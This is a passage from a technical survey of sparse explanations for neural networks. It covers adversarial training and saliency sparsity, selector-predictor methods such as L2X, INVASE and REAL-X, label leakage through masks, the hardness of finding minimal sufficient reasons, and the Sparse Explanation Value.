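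In October 2026, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. As the numbers of examples and hidden units grow, and $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matched rates (such as $n$ hidden units and $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ examples), the best networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. The preference for a small L1 norm affects this limit only if several classifiers achieve that loss. The limit is then one of them that minimises the average L1 norm of its input gradient plus a measure of its complexity.

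In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the labels in a central square are random, so every decision boundary there is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a very irregular boundary through the square. Adversarial training produced boundaries mostly parallel to the axes when it limited the change to each feature, and roughly diagonal ones when it limited the Euclidean size of the change. Near a boundary parallel to an axis, the prediction depends on only one feature, and that feature can differ between stretches of the boundary. The one-layer theorem cannot account for this per-input sparsity.

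The proof covers only a variant of adversarial training that penalises the worst change in the network's output instead of its loss, and that matches the usual method only for particular loss functions. It also assumes that training finds a network very close to the best one, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that the effect extends to networks with hidden layers. In a network with one hidden layer that tells frogs from ships, the Hoyer measure of gradient sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after the variant. In deeper image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measure also rose with $\varepsilon$. The Hoyer measure doesn't depend on scale, so these gradients were more concentrated as well as smaller. Networks trained with a small $\varepsilon$ were about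 as accurate as ordinary ones. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were close to it.

In the most informative test, which changed only the type of limit, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit reduced the L1 norm of the gradient but didn't raise the Hoyer measure, which fell slightly as the limit grew. Robustness alone therefore doesn't seem to make gradients sparse, and the limit on each feature matters. Ross found no such difference when he compared L1 and L2 gradient penalties on CIFAR-10. The experiments differed in both their networks and how they applied the constraint, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

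### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, repeated the comparison on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They calculated the Gini index on 1,000 test images that all their networks classified correctly.

| Dataset | Gini of input gradients, ordinary → adversarial | Gini of integrated gradients, ordinary → adversarial | Accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
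| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 89.9% → 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 90.9% → 80.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 96.3% → 70.8% |

The effect holds on the first two datasets, and the gains in sparsity are larger for the input gradient than for integrated gradients. Accuracy also fell by about ten points, probably because the $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is about 25 times the value that Chalasani and colleagues used. On ImageNette, the network lost a quarter of its accuracy with almost no gain in sparsity. It also classified only 12% of adversarial examples correctly, so the training may have worked badly there.

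Bhusal and colleagues also tested stability. When they added random noise to the images, the explanations of the adversarially trained networks changed less. But on all three datasets, they changed more relative to the change in the logits. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for input gradients. A robust network's logits move less, which raises the ratio, so the rise may not mean that the explanations became more erratic. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training lowered the ratio to 11.8 and changed the Gini index by only 0.01. In deep networks, unlike in the one-layer theorem, whether adversarial training makes explanations more stable therefore depends on the measure.

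In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result, from networks trained to recognise traffic signs. On German signs, adversarial training with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 raised the Gini index by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the attribution method. On American signs it lowered the index by 0.03 to 0.05, although accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial training with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 also lowered the index for a different network on the American signs, by 0.01 to 0.03.

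Suwal and colleagues attribute this to the images' low resolution, but adversarial training made attributions sparser on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are also small. A difference in measurement is also unlikely to be the cause, because Bhusal and Rastogi worked on both studies and used the same index. The drops are small and the paper gives no error bars, so some could be due to chance. Still, none of the American results shows a gain like those on other images, which reached 0.20. Anyone who uses adversarial training to get shorter explanations therefore has reason to measure sparsity on their own data.

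## Can a network be built to read only the features it selects?

A network can enforce sparsity directly if it has two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the input and outputs a mask, a list with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each one to hide. The predictor then classifies the masked input. Gradient penalties, attribution priors and adversarial training only discourage a network from relying on many features, whereas this predictor has no access to the values of hidden features. The main weakness of the design is that the selector still reads the whole input.

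Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the best-known methods of this kind in a common form:

$$\max_{\theta,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\Big[\log q_\theta\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\lambda R(s)\Big].$$

The selector $q_\beta$ assigns a probability to each mask $s$, and $m(x,s)$ is the input with the unselected features hidden. The predictor $q_\theta$ gives the probability of the label $y$, and $R(s)$ is usually the number of ones in the mask. The first term rewards masks that leave enough information to predict the label, and the second applies a penalty of $\lambda$ for each feature kept.

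### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Suppose the selector scores each column of a loan application and keeps the columns with positive scores. A small change in a score usually doesn't change the mask, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to the scores. A count of nonzero attributions has the same problem.

Choosing columns at random solves this. Suppose the selector keeps a column with probability $\pi$, and the loss is 0.3 when the predictor receives the column and 0.9 when it doesn't. The average loss is then $0.3\pi+0.9(1-\pi)$, which has a slope of −0.6 in $\pi$, so training should raise $\pi$. With forty columns there are too many masks to average over, so in practice one has to estimate the slope from a few random masks.

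The simplest estimate multiplies the loss of one randomly drawn mask by the derivative of that mask's log probability. At $\pi=0.5$, this derivative is 2 if the column is kept and −2 if it is hidden, so the estimate is either 0.6 or −1.8. The average is −0.6, which is correct, but half of the draws have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline from the loss reduces the noise without changing the average. With a baseline of 0.6, the two losses become −0.3 and 0.3, and both draws give exactly −0.6.

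*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains a selector in this way. A third network reads all the features, and its loss serves as the baseline. This setup is called actor-critic training and comes from reinforcement learning. The selector chooses a mask, and the predictor's loss measures how good the choice was.

The other common solution replaces the yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, use this in their method L2X. The selector gives each feature a probability $p_i$, adds random noise $G_i$ to its logarithm, and computes

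$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}} .$$

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so feature $i$ has the largest noisy score with probability exactly $p_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $C$ is to selecting a single feature. For example, if three features have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the noise is 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5, then $C$ is about $(0.61,\,0.35,\,0.04)$ at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues use, it is $(0.996,\,0.004,\,0)$, which is almost a mask but still has a slope with respect to each probability. To select up to $k$ features, L2X draws $k$ such vectors and takes the largest value for each feature. After training, it keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores.

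### Stochastic gates

Yang and colleagues use a third approach in their locally sparse networks, where each feature passes through a gate between 0 and 1. For feature $i$ of example $n$, a gating network computes a number $\mu_i^{(n)}$ between −1 and 1, and the gate is

$$z_i^{(n)}=\max\big(0,\,\min(1,\;0.5+\mu_i^{(n)}+\varepsilon_i^{(n)})\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_i^{(n)}$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gating network and the predictor $f_\theta$ train together to minimise

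$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x^{(n)}\odot z^{(n)}),\,y^{(n)}\big)+\lambda_1\|z^{(n)}\|_0+\lambda_2\sum_m K_{nm}\,\|z^{(n)}-z^{(m)}\|_2^2\Big].$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its gate. The second term counts the open gates. The third term makes similar inputs use similar features, because $K_{nm}$ is large only when examples $n$ and $m$ are alike.

The count itself has no useful slope, but its average over the noise does. A gate is open if $0.5+\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$ is above zero, so the expected number of open gates for one example is

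$$\sum_i\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i+0.5}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here is the calculation for one loan applicant with $\sigma=0.5$.

| | Income | Loan size | Years in job | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\mu_i$ from the gating network | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the gate is open | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.995 |
| Noise in one training step | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
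| Gate in that training step | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gate without noise | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The expected number of open gates is 2.55. The model adds no noise when it makes real predictions, so its predictor receives 0.7 times the loan size, the full credit history, and zeros for the other two columns. Yang and colleagues report that most gates end up at 0 or 1 in practice.

The noise also lets training reopen a gate that would otherwise stay closed. The gate for years in the job would be closed without noise, and small changes in $\mu$ would have no effect. Because the noise opens it in 42% of training steps, training can still increase $\mu$ if the column is useful. The penalty acts mostly on gates like this one, which are sometimes open and sometimes closed. Its slope with respect to $\mu$ is $0.78\lambda_1$ for years in the job but only $0.03\lambda_1$ for credit history, whose gate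 is almost always open.

On six datasets with thousands of columns and few examples, a version of this design with a linear predictor had the best median rank among 13 methods. On one dataset, with 136 training examples and 5,748 columns, it reached 92.6% accuracy with a median of 6 features per example. The lasso reached 87.7% with 49 features, and an ordinary network reached 62.6%. On a colon dataset, it beat the lasso by only two points, and each test set contained 13 examples, so one error changes the accuracy by almost eight points.

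A survival model with these gates selected different features for different patients in a breast cancer dataset. It selected age and tumour size for 57.2% of patients and a lymph-node ratio alone for 1.2%.

### Selecting words

For text, the selected words are called a rationale. In 2016, Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola trained a selector and a predictor together, using random masks and the noisy slope estimate above. Their loss penalizes every selected word and every switch between selected and unselected words. Four adjacent words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while four scattered words cause eight, so the loss favors phrases over isolated words. In 2019, Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov replaced the noisy estimate with random gates that can be exactly 0 or 1 but still have a usable slope. They also let the user set a target for the share of words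 selected, since the predictor's accuracy depends on the rationale's length.

L2X also selects words, but to explain an existing classifier, so its predictor learns to reproduce that classifier's probabilities instead of the true labels. This produces a second model that reads only $k$ words, while the original classifier still reads the whole review.

### A network that writes a linear model for each input

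In the methods described so far, the predictor can be any network, so a reader learns which features it received but not how it used them. A few methods therefore restrict the final step to a weighted sum and use a network to compute the weights for each input.

*The Contextual Lasso* predicts from $\sum_j x_j\beta_j(z)$, where $x$ holds the explanatory features and $z$ the contextual ones. In a model of Beijing house prices, for example, the context is the location. The coefficient for having a lift is zero in the inner city, where older buildings typically have none, but not elsewhere.

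The network first computes a full set of coefficients $\eta(z_i)$ for each of the $n$ training examples. A final layer then replaces them with the closest coefficients whose average L1 norm is at most $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\eta(z_i)-\beta_i\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\beta_i\|_1\le\lambda .$$

This is a projection onto an L1 ball, the set of all coefficients that satisfy the limit. The solution subtracts one threshold, $t$, from the magnitude of every coefficient and sets those below the threshold to zero. To find $t$, the algorithm sorts all the magnitudes from largest to smallest, $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$, finds the largest $k$ for which

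$$\mu_k>\frac{\sum_{l=1}^k\mu_l-n\lambda}{k},$$

and sets $t$ to the right-hand side for that $k$.

Suppose two houses have coefficients $(2,\,-1.5,\,0.3)$ and $(0.4,\,1,\,0.2)$, and $\lambda=1.5$, so the total L1 norm may be at most 3. The sorted magnitudes are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three add up to 4.5, which gives $(4.5-3)/3=0.5$, and the third magnitude is larger than this. The first four give $(4.9-3)/4=0.475$, but the fourth magnitude is smaller than this. The threshold is therefore 0.5, and the new coefficients are $(1.5,\,-1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.5,\,0)$.

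The first house keeps two features and the second keeps one. If each house had its own limit of 1.5, the first would still keep two, but the second would keep all three because its coefficients were already small. Sharing the limit lets the number of features vary with the context. After training, the threshold stays fixed, so the prediction for a new house doesn't depend on which other houses are in the batch.

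The paper tests the method on predicting energy use in a Belgian home, with 25 temperature, humidity and weather readings as explanatory features and the time and date as context. The second task is to predict the progression of Parkinson's disease from 16 voice measurements, with age and sex as context. The table shows the loss divided by the loss from always predicting the same value, so 1 means that the features didn't help.

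| Method | Energy: loss; features | Parkinson's: loss; features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasso | 0.690; 11.6 | 0.885; 3.1 |
| Deep network | 0.433; 25 | 0.367; 16 |
| LassoNet | 0.423; 25 | 0.263; 15.5 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356; 2.8 | 0.113; 1.6 |

On the energy data, the model with the fewest features also has the lowest loss. Without the L1 limit, the same model had a loss of 0.387, so much of its advantage over the deep network comes from separating context from explanation, and the rest from sparsity. But the feature counts leave out the context. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median number of sensor readings it uses is zero, and the prediction then depends on the time alone.

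The Parkinson's result needs more caution. The 5,875 recordings come from only 42 patients, and the paper splits them at random, apparently without keeping each patient's recordings together. With so few patients, age and sex may almost identify each one. The network could therefore learn a separate formula for each patient and reuse it on that patient's test recordings. The deep network could do the same, but the experiment doesn't show how well either model would predict for a new patient.

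In *Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020) use the same input for both context and explanation. Their network reads the original input, such as a full sentence, and produces one weight for each feature of a simplified version, such as a list of the words it contains. A gate keeps exactly $K$ weights by applying the Gumbel approximation to the squared weights $K$ times, each time excluding the features already chosen. The network receives no gradient through features with closed gates, so training with a small $K$ often failed. They therefore start with a larger $K$, such as 10, and a high temperature, then lower both.

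| Method | Number of features | What the predictor learns to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | $k$ for every input | Outputs of an existing model |
| INVASE | Varies | Labels or outputs of an existing model |
| Locally sparse networks | Varies | Labels |
| Contextual lasso | Varies | Labels |
| Sparse linear generators | $K$ for every input | Labels |

Yoshikawa and Iwata tested their method on handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. The simplified input was a coarse 7 by 7 pixel image. With $K=1$, the model classified 99.4% of the digits correctly, although its linear formula used only one coarse pixel. A lasso limited to one coarse pixel reached 52.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

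One coarse pixel can't contain enough information to tell these groups of digits apart. The prediction is the pixel's brightness times its weight, and brightness is never negative, so the sign of the weight determines the class. The network can recognise the digit from the full image, then give any pixel that the digit covers a weight with the sign for that class. The linear formula is very short, but it doesn't show how the network recognised the digit.

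### The selector can give away the answer

Jethani and colleagues show that selectors have the same problem even when they only choose features and don't output weights. Suppose a selector reads all forty columns of a loan application and predicts whether the bank should approve it. It then shows the predictor only the applicant's phone number if the answer is yes, and only the postcode if the answer is no. The predictor learns that a visible phone number means approval, whatever the number is. The selector and predictor together are as accurate as a model that reads every column, and each explanation contains one feature, but neither column has anything to do with the decision.

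The training objective favours encoding the label in the mask, meaning the choice of which features to select. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature for each input. When the label is uncertain, the mask can also encode probabilities. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and each selection can represent a different set of probabilities.

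In an MNIST experiment, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly after selecting a single pixel from each image. A black-or-white pixel has only two values, so a classifier that always reads the same pixel can output at most two digits and gets about a fifth of the images right. The rest of the information the classifier uses must come from which pixel L2X selects.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the prognosis should draw on heart imaging, while if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and pass only the relevant image to the predictor. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the explanation omits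 troponin even though it matters for every patient.

### Training the predictor on random masks

Both problems arise because the predictor learns what the selector's choices mean. The remedy of Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks instead:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,r))\big],\qquad \max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\big[\log q_\theta(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\|s\|_0\big].$$

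The mask $r$ keeps each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. In the loan example, the phone number is now visible equally often for approved and refused applicants, so its visibility doesn't indicate the decision. The selector can only improve the prediction by revealing columns whose values help. The paper's test for other methods, EVAL-X, also trains a new predictor on random masks, then measures that predictor's accuracy on the features a selector chose.

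On MNIST, they used the smallest selection for each method that kept its accuracy within 5% of a model with all the pixels.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X with joint training | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because those methods differ only in how they train the predictor. Training it on random masks raised accuracy under EVAL-X by 30 points. On three synthetic datasets where one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X and INVASE selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to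 3.57.

EVAL-X may underestimate the accuracy that very small selections allow. The random masks used to train it keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and practically never fewer than 300, so it isn't trained to classify from single pixels. Its 11.4% accuracy for L2X matches that of answering "one" for every image. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X agreed well with separate models trained for each subset of features, but training a model for every subset of 784 pixels is infeasible. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel can't support an accuracy of 96%.

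REAL-X's accuracy still fell by seven points under EVAL-X, even though both predictors train in the same way. The selector probably learned to exploit its own predictor's errors. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features on the synthetic data. On one of the three datasets, 10.7% of its selected features were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

In 2023, Neil Jethani, Adriel Saporta and Rajesh Ranganath extended the concern to other explanations, calling it label leakage. Methods such as LIME and SHAP explain one chosen class, and the features they highlight can make that class look more likely than the full input does. The researchers propose favouring features that give nearly the same probabilities for all classes as the full input does.

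### Which results survive the objection

The danger is greatest when the selection is very small and the selector and predictor train together. L2X looks much better on film reviews, where Chen and colleagues selected ten words from reviews that average 231 words. Given only these words, the original classifier made the same prediction as it had from the full review over 90% of the time. It had never trained with the selector, so it couldn't have learned a code. People who read only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews. The words must therefore carry most of the sentiment.

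The MNIST results of Yang and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their network reached 98.45% accuracy with a median of seven pixels per image. As evidence that these pixels are informative, they report that a separate classifier trained on the masked images was 98.4% accurate. They also report that k-means, which groups images without using labels, matched the true digits for 98% of the masked images, compared with about 55% of the originals. But masking can't add information about the digit, so if the groups are so much clearer after masking, the selector must have made the digit easier to read from the mask. Jethani and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on masked inputs can learn a selector's code, so the separate classifier's accuracy can't rule one out.

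Yang and colleagues suspect that TabNet, a rival method, encodes its predictions in its choice of pixels, because it selects black pixels outside the digit. Their own model could also encode its predictions while selecting pixels on the digit. It multiplies hidden pixels by zero, so a selected black pixel looks the same as a hidden one, and only bright pixels can carry a code. The nonlinear version of their model also reached 90.3% on a four-class problem using a median of one column out of 5,748. One column could be that informative in biological data, but encoding could also produce this pattern, according to the theorem of Jethani and colleagues. An evaluation with random masks would help determine which explanation is right.

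The contextual lasso is less exposed to this problem because the network that sets the coefficients reads only the context, so it can't encode one sensor reading in the coefficient of another. The network can still use the context in ways that the linear formula doesn't show, as the Parkinson's data suggest, but the user knows which features the context contains.

Limiting information instead of the number of features doesn't obviously solve the problem. Ji and colleagues list a family of methods that reward selected features for the information they carry about the label and penalise them for the information they carry about the whole input. But identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, far less than describing even a small part of an image. A code that conveys only the answer would therefore score very well under this objective.

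## How few features are enough to settle a decision?

A selector that reads the whole input can encode the answer in which features it selects, so a small selection doesn't show that those features settle the decision. A more direct test is to keep some features fixed, replace the others, and check whether the decision stays the same. If it does, the fixed features are a sufficient reason for the decision. The size of the smallest sufficient reason is a natural measure of how many features are enough to settle a decision, but it varies greatly with what replaces the other features.

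### Three kinds of sufficient reason

Suppose a classifier assigns the class $c(x)$ to an input $x$. Let $S$ be the set of features that keep their values, and let $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ be the input that takes those features from $x$ and all the others from a second input $z$. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three definitions by the choice of $z$:

- $S$ is a baseline sufficient reason if $c(x_S;z_{\bar S})=c(x)$ for one fixed baseline $z$, such as a black image.
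- $S$ is a probabilistic sufficient reason if random replacements from a distribution $\mathcal D$ rarely change the class: $\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}[c(z)=c(x)\mid z_S=x_S]\ge 1-\delta$.
- $S$ is a robust sufficient reason if $c(x_S;z_{\bar S})=c(x)$ for every $z$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Without a limit on the distance, $S$ guarantees the decision whatever the other features are.

Three functions of bits show how much the number of features needed to settle a decision can vary. Parity returns 1 if an odd number of its bits are 1. Majority returns whichever value most of its bits have. A multiplexer with 3 address bits and 8 data bits reads the address as a number from 0 to 7 and returns the data bit at that position. The table gives the size of the smallest sufficient reason for each function.

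| Function | Others may take any value | Others random, 95% certainty | Others set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of 101 bits | 101 | 101 | 0 or 1 |
| Majority of 101 bits | 51 | 16 | 0 or 51 |
| Multiplexer with 11 bits | 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |

A set of bits settles the output if changing the other bits can't change it. For parity, the set must include every bit, because flipping any one of them changes the result. Majority over 101 bits needs 51 matching bits, since the other 51 could outnumber a set of 50. The 11-bit multiplexer needs only four, the three address bits and the data bit they point to. Leaving out an address bit doesn't make the set smaller, because it must then include a second data bit. Although four bits are enough for each input, a method that selects features globally can't discard any of the 11, because each matters for some inputs.

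Fewer features are enough when the replacement values are random rather than chosen to change the decision. If 16 bits of a majority input stay at 1 and the other 85 are random, the result is still 1 with a probability of about 96%. The last column contains zeros where an all-zeros baseline gets the same result as the input, so no feature has to keep its value and the explanation is empty. A useful baseline therefore has to receive a different decision from the input.

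### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason of a neural network is NP-complete for a fixed baseline. Checking a proposed set takes only one run of the network, but every known method for finding the smallest set can take exponential time. The problem is harder still for robust and probabilistic reasons, because even checking a single set is difficult. Checking a robust reason requires ruling out every permitted change to the remaining features, and finding the smallest one is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Checking a probabilistic reason requires working out what share of the replacements would leave the decision unchanged, and finding the smallest one is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard.

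A second theorem shows that it is hard even to guarantee a set close to the smallest size. With $n$ features, it is NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic reason guaranteed to be within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any positive $\epsilon$. Listing all the features already achieves a factor of $n$, so no efficient method can guarantee much better unless P equals NP. For robust reasons, the theorem covers factors up to roughly the square root of $n$.

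The published proof for baselines has a gap, although the result is correct. Bassan and colleagues build a network from a graph so that the points outside the largest clique (the largest group of points that all connect to each other) form the smallest sufficient reason. This shows that finding the smallest reason exactly is hard, but a good approximation of the smallest reason doesn't necessarily give a good approximation of the largest clique. If the largest clique contains 500 of 1,000 points, the smallest reason has 500 features. A list of all 1,000 features is only twice as long as necessary, but it leaves out no points and so identifies no clique.

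A different construction closes the gap. It uses a network that keeps its decision only if the retained features solve a hard logical puzzle involving a small group of features, or if every feature keeps its value. The smallest set of features that settles the decision is then small if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise contains every feature. Any method with a useful guarantee could tell these two cases apart, and so would solve the puzzle.

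These theorems describe the worst case, and search methods can still find small sets of features for many real networks. But these methods test inputs that mix real values with replacements, such as a few pen strokes surrounded by random pixels. An ordinary network has never trained on anything similar, so its response may not reliably show which features settle its decisions on real images.

### Training a network to output a sufficient reason

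Bassan and colleagues train a network to produce a sufficient reason along with each prediction, and call the method sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One, $h_1(x)$, gives the class probabilities. The other, $h_2(x)$, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set $S$. The network then makes a second pass on the masked input $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$. Training minimises

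$$H\big(t,\,h_1(x)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(c(x),\,h_1(x_S;z_{\bar S})\big)+\xi\,\|h_2(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, $t$ is the true label and $c(x)$ is the class predicted in the first pass. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The faithfulness loss in the middle is low when the second pass favours the same class as the first. The last term, the cardinality loss, pushes the numbers in $h_2$ towards zero. Without it, the network could satisfy the faithfulness loss by keeping every feature. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and searched for a good $\xi$ between $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-5}$ for images and between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$ for text.

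Each definition has its own masking strategy. Baseline masking replaces the features outside $S$ with black pixels in images, or with the placeholder that the language model BERT uses for hidden words in text. Probabilistic masking replaces them with random pixel values or words. Robust masking runs projected gradient descent on them, which amounts to adversarial training with the features in $S$ held fixed.

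The threshold of 0.5 creates the same difficulty as a selector's yes-or-no choice. As written, the faithfulness loss has no gradient with respect to $h_2$. It trains the network to predict from whatever features $S$ contains, but it affects the choice of features only through the shared layers. Consistent with this reading, Bassan and colleagues observed that when $\xi$ was close to zero, the part of the network that produces $h_2$ hardly changed during training, and $S$ stayed at about half of the features, as one would expect from random initial weights.

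### Results on images and text

The image experiments compare networks trained with robust masking to Anchors, SIS and a gradient-based search, three methods that search for sufficient sets in ordinary networks. The table gives the average set size as a share of all features, then faithfulness, the share of test images for which the set remained sufficient under attack.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
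| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchors | 8.98%; 97.5% | 20.88%; 86.5% | 20.29%; 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.35%; 98.1% | 0.87%; 84.6% | 0.15%; 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.36%; 97.6% | 60.70%; 92.4% | 78.97%; 90.9% |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42%; 99.3% | 12.99%; 90.4% | 0.46%; 80.9% |

Sufficient subset training finds both smaller and more faithful sets than the search methods only on MNIST. On the other datasets, its sets are larger but more faithful than those from SIS, and smaller but less faithful than those from the gradient search. It is much faster, taking about 0.0001 seconds per explanation on ImageNet, compared with two to four and a half minutes for the search methods. Training took 80 hours instead of 21, but compared with Anchors, the method saves enough time to make up for the longer training after about 1,800 explanations. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell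 by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

The faithfulness figures favour the new method, because only its networks were trained against the attack used in the test. It would be fairer to run all four methods on the same network, or to check how often a random feature set of the same size is sufficient.

The attack is also mild, changing each pixel by at most 0.12, so the digit stays visible outside $S$. If a network can withstand such changes to every pixel, the empty set is a robust sufficient reason. The tiny sets on MNIST may therefore show mainly that the network became robust. Bassan and colleagues tested each MNIST network under all three kinds of replacement to see how much each set depends on how its network was trained.

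| Masking in training | Size of set | Faithful under attack | Faithful with random pixels | Faithful with black pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 1.42% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 11.8% |
| Probabilistic | 0.65% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Baseline | 23.69% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

The first two networks keep about 11 and 5 pixels per image. When all the other pixels turn black, the networks repeat their original prediction about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. They never trained on mostly black images, which may explain part of the failure. These sets pass the other two tests, but the random pixels stayed close to the original ones, so neither test removes the rest of the digit. The set of about 186 pixels passes all three tests and is the most credible count of the three, though it lowers accuracy by 1.26 points. Even in that set, the positions of the retained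 pixels could convey the answer, as they can in selector networks.

On text the sets are much longer. When a placeholder replaced the removed words, the network kept 29% of the words in film reviews and 39% in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When random words replaced them, it kept 50% and 54%. In all four cases, the sets were faithful at least 95% of the time under the replacement used in training, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But training starts with half of the features, so the longer sets may be partly arbitrary. On film reviews, SIS found sets of 23% in an ordinary network, and under the placeholder these were faithful 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the trained network. The trained network's main advantage there was speed, since it produced an explanation in about a millisecond and SIS took 15 seconds.

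### Counting the changes that reverse a decision

A person refused a loan may care more about what would reverse the refusal than about what guarantees it. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) of Sun and colleagues addresses both questions by comparing the person with a reference point $\tilde x$ that receives the opposite decision. The reference usually has typical values for the opposite class, such as the average of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature.

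Let $f$ be 1 for the decision we want to explain and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ be a list of ones and zeros, and let $x_b$ be the input that takes feature $i$ from the applicant if $b_i=1$ and from the reference if $b_i=0$. Then

$$\mathrm{SEV}^+=\min_b\|b\|_0\ \text{ subject to } f(x_b)=1,\qquad \mathrm{SEV}^-=\min_b\|\mathbf 1-b\|_0\ \text{ subject to } f(x_b)=0 .$$

SEV+ is the smallest number of the applicant's values that, when substituted into the reference, produce her decision. It equals the size of the smallest baseline sufficient reason when the reference is the baseline. SEV− is the smallest number of her values that, when replaced with the reference's values, reverse the decision.

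In an example from the paper, a model gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who rents her home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference, which the model rates as low risk, has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Changing only the reference's loan to the larger amount makes it high risk, so SEV+ is 1. Reducing only the applicant's loan doesn't make her low risk, because renting and a high-school education together also make an application high risk. To reverse the decision, she has to change the loan and one of the other two features, so SEV− is 2.

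The two counts can be far apart. For the majority function, if an input has 51 ones and 50 zeros, it takes all 51 ones to guarantee the result, but changing one of them reverses it. The gap is larger for parity, where it takes all 101 bits to guarantee the result and changing any one reverses it.

Sun and colleagues compute both values by checking every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on. This usually takes milliseconds because most decisions depend on few features. But with 23 features and a limit of six changes, there are 145,499 combinations, and the slowest search on a credit dataset with that many features took 69 seconds.

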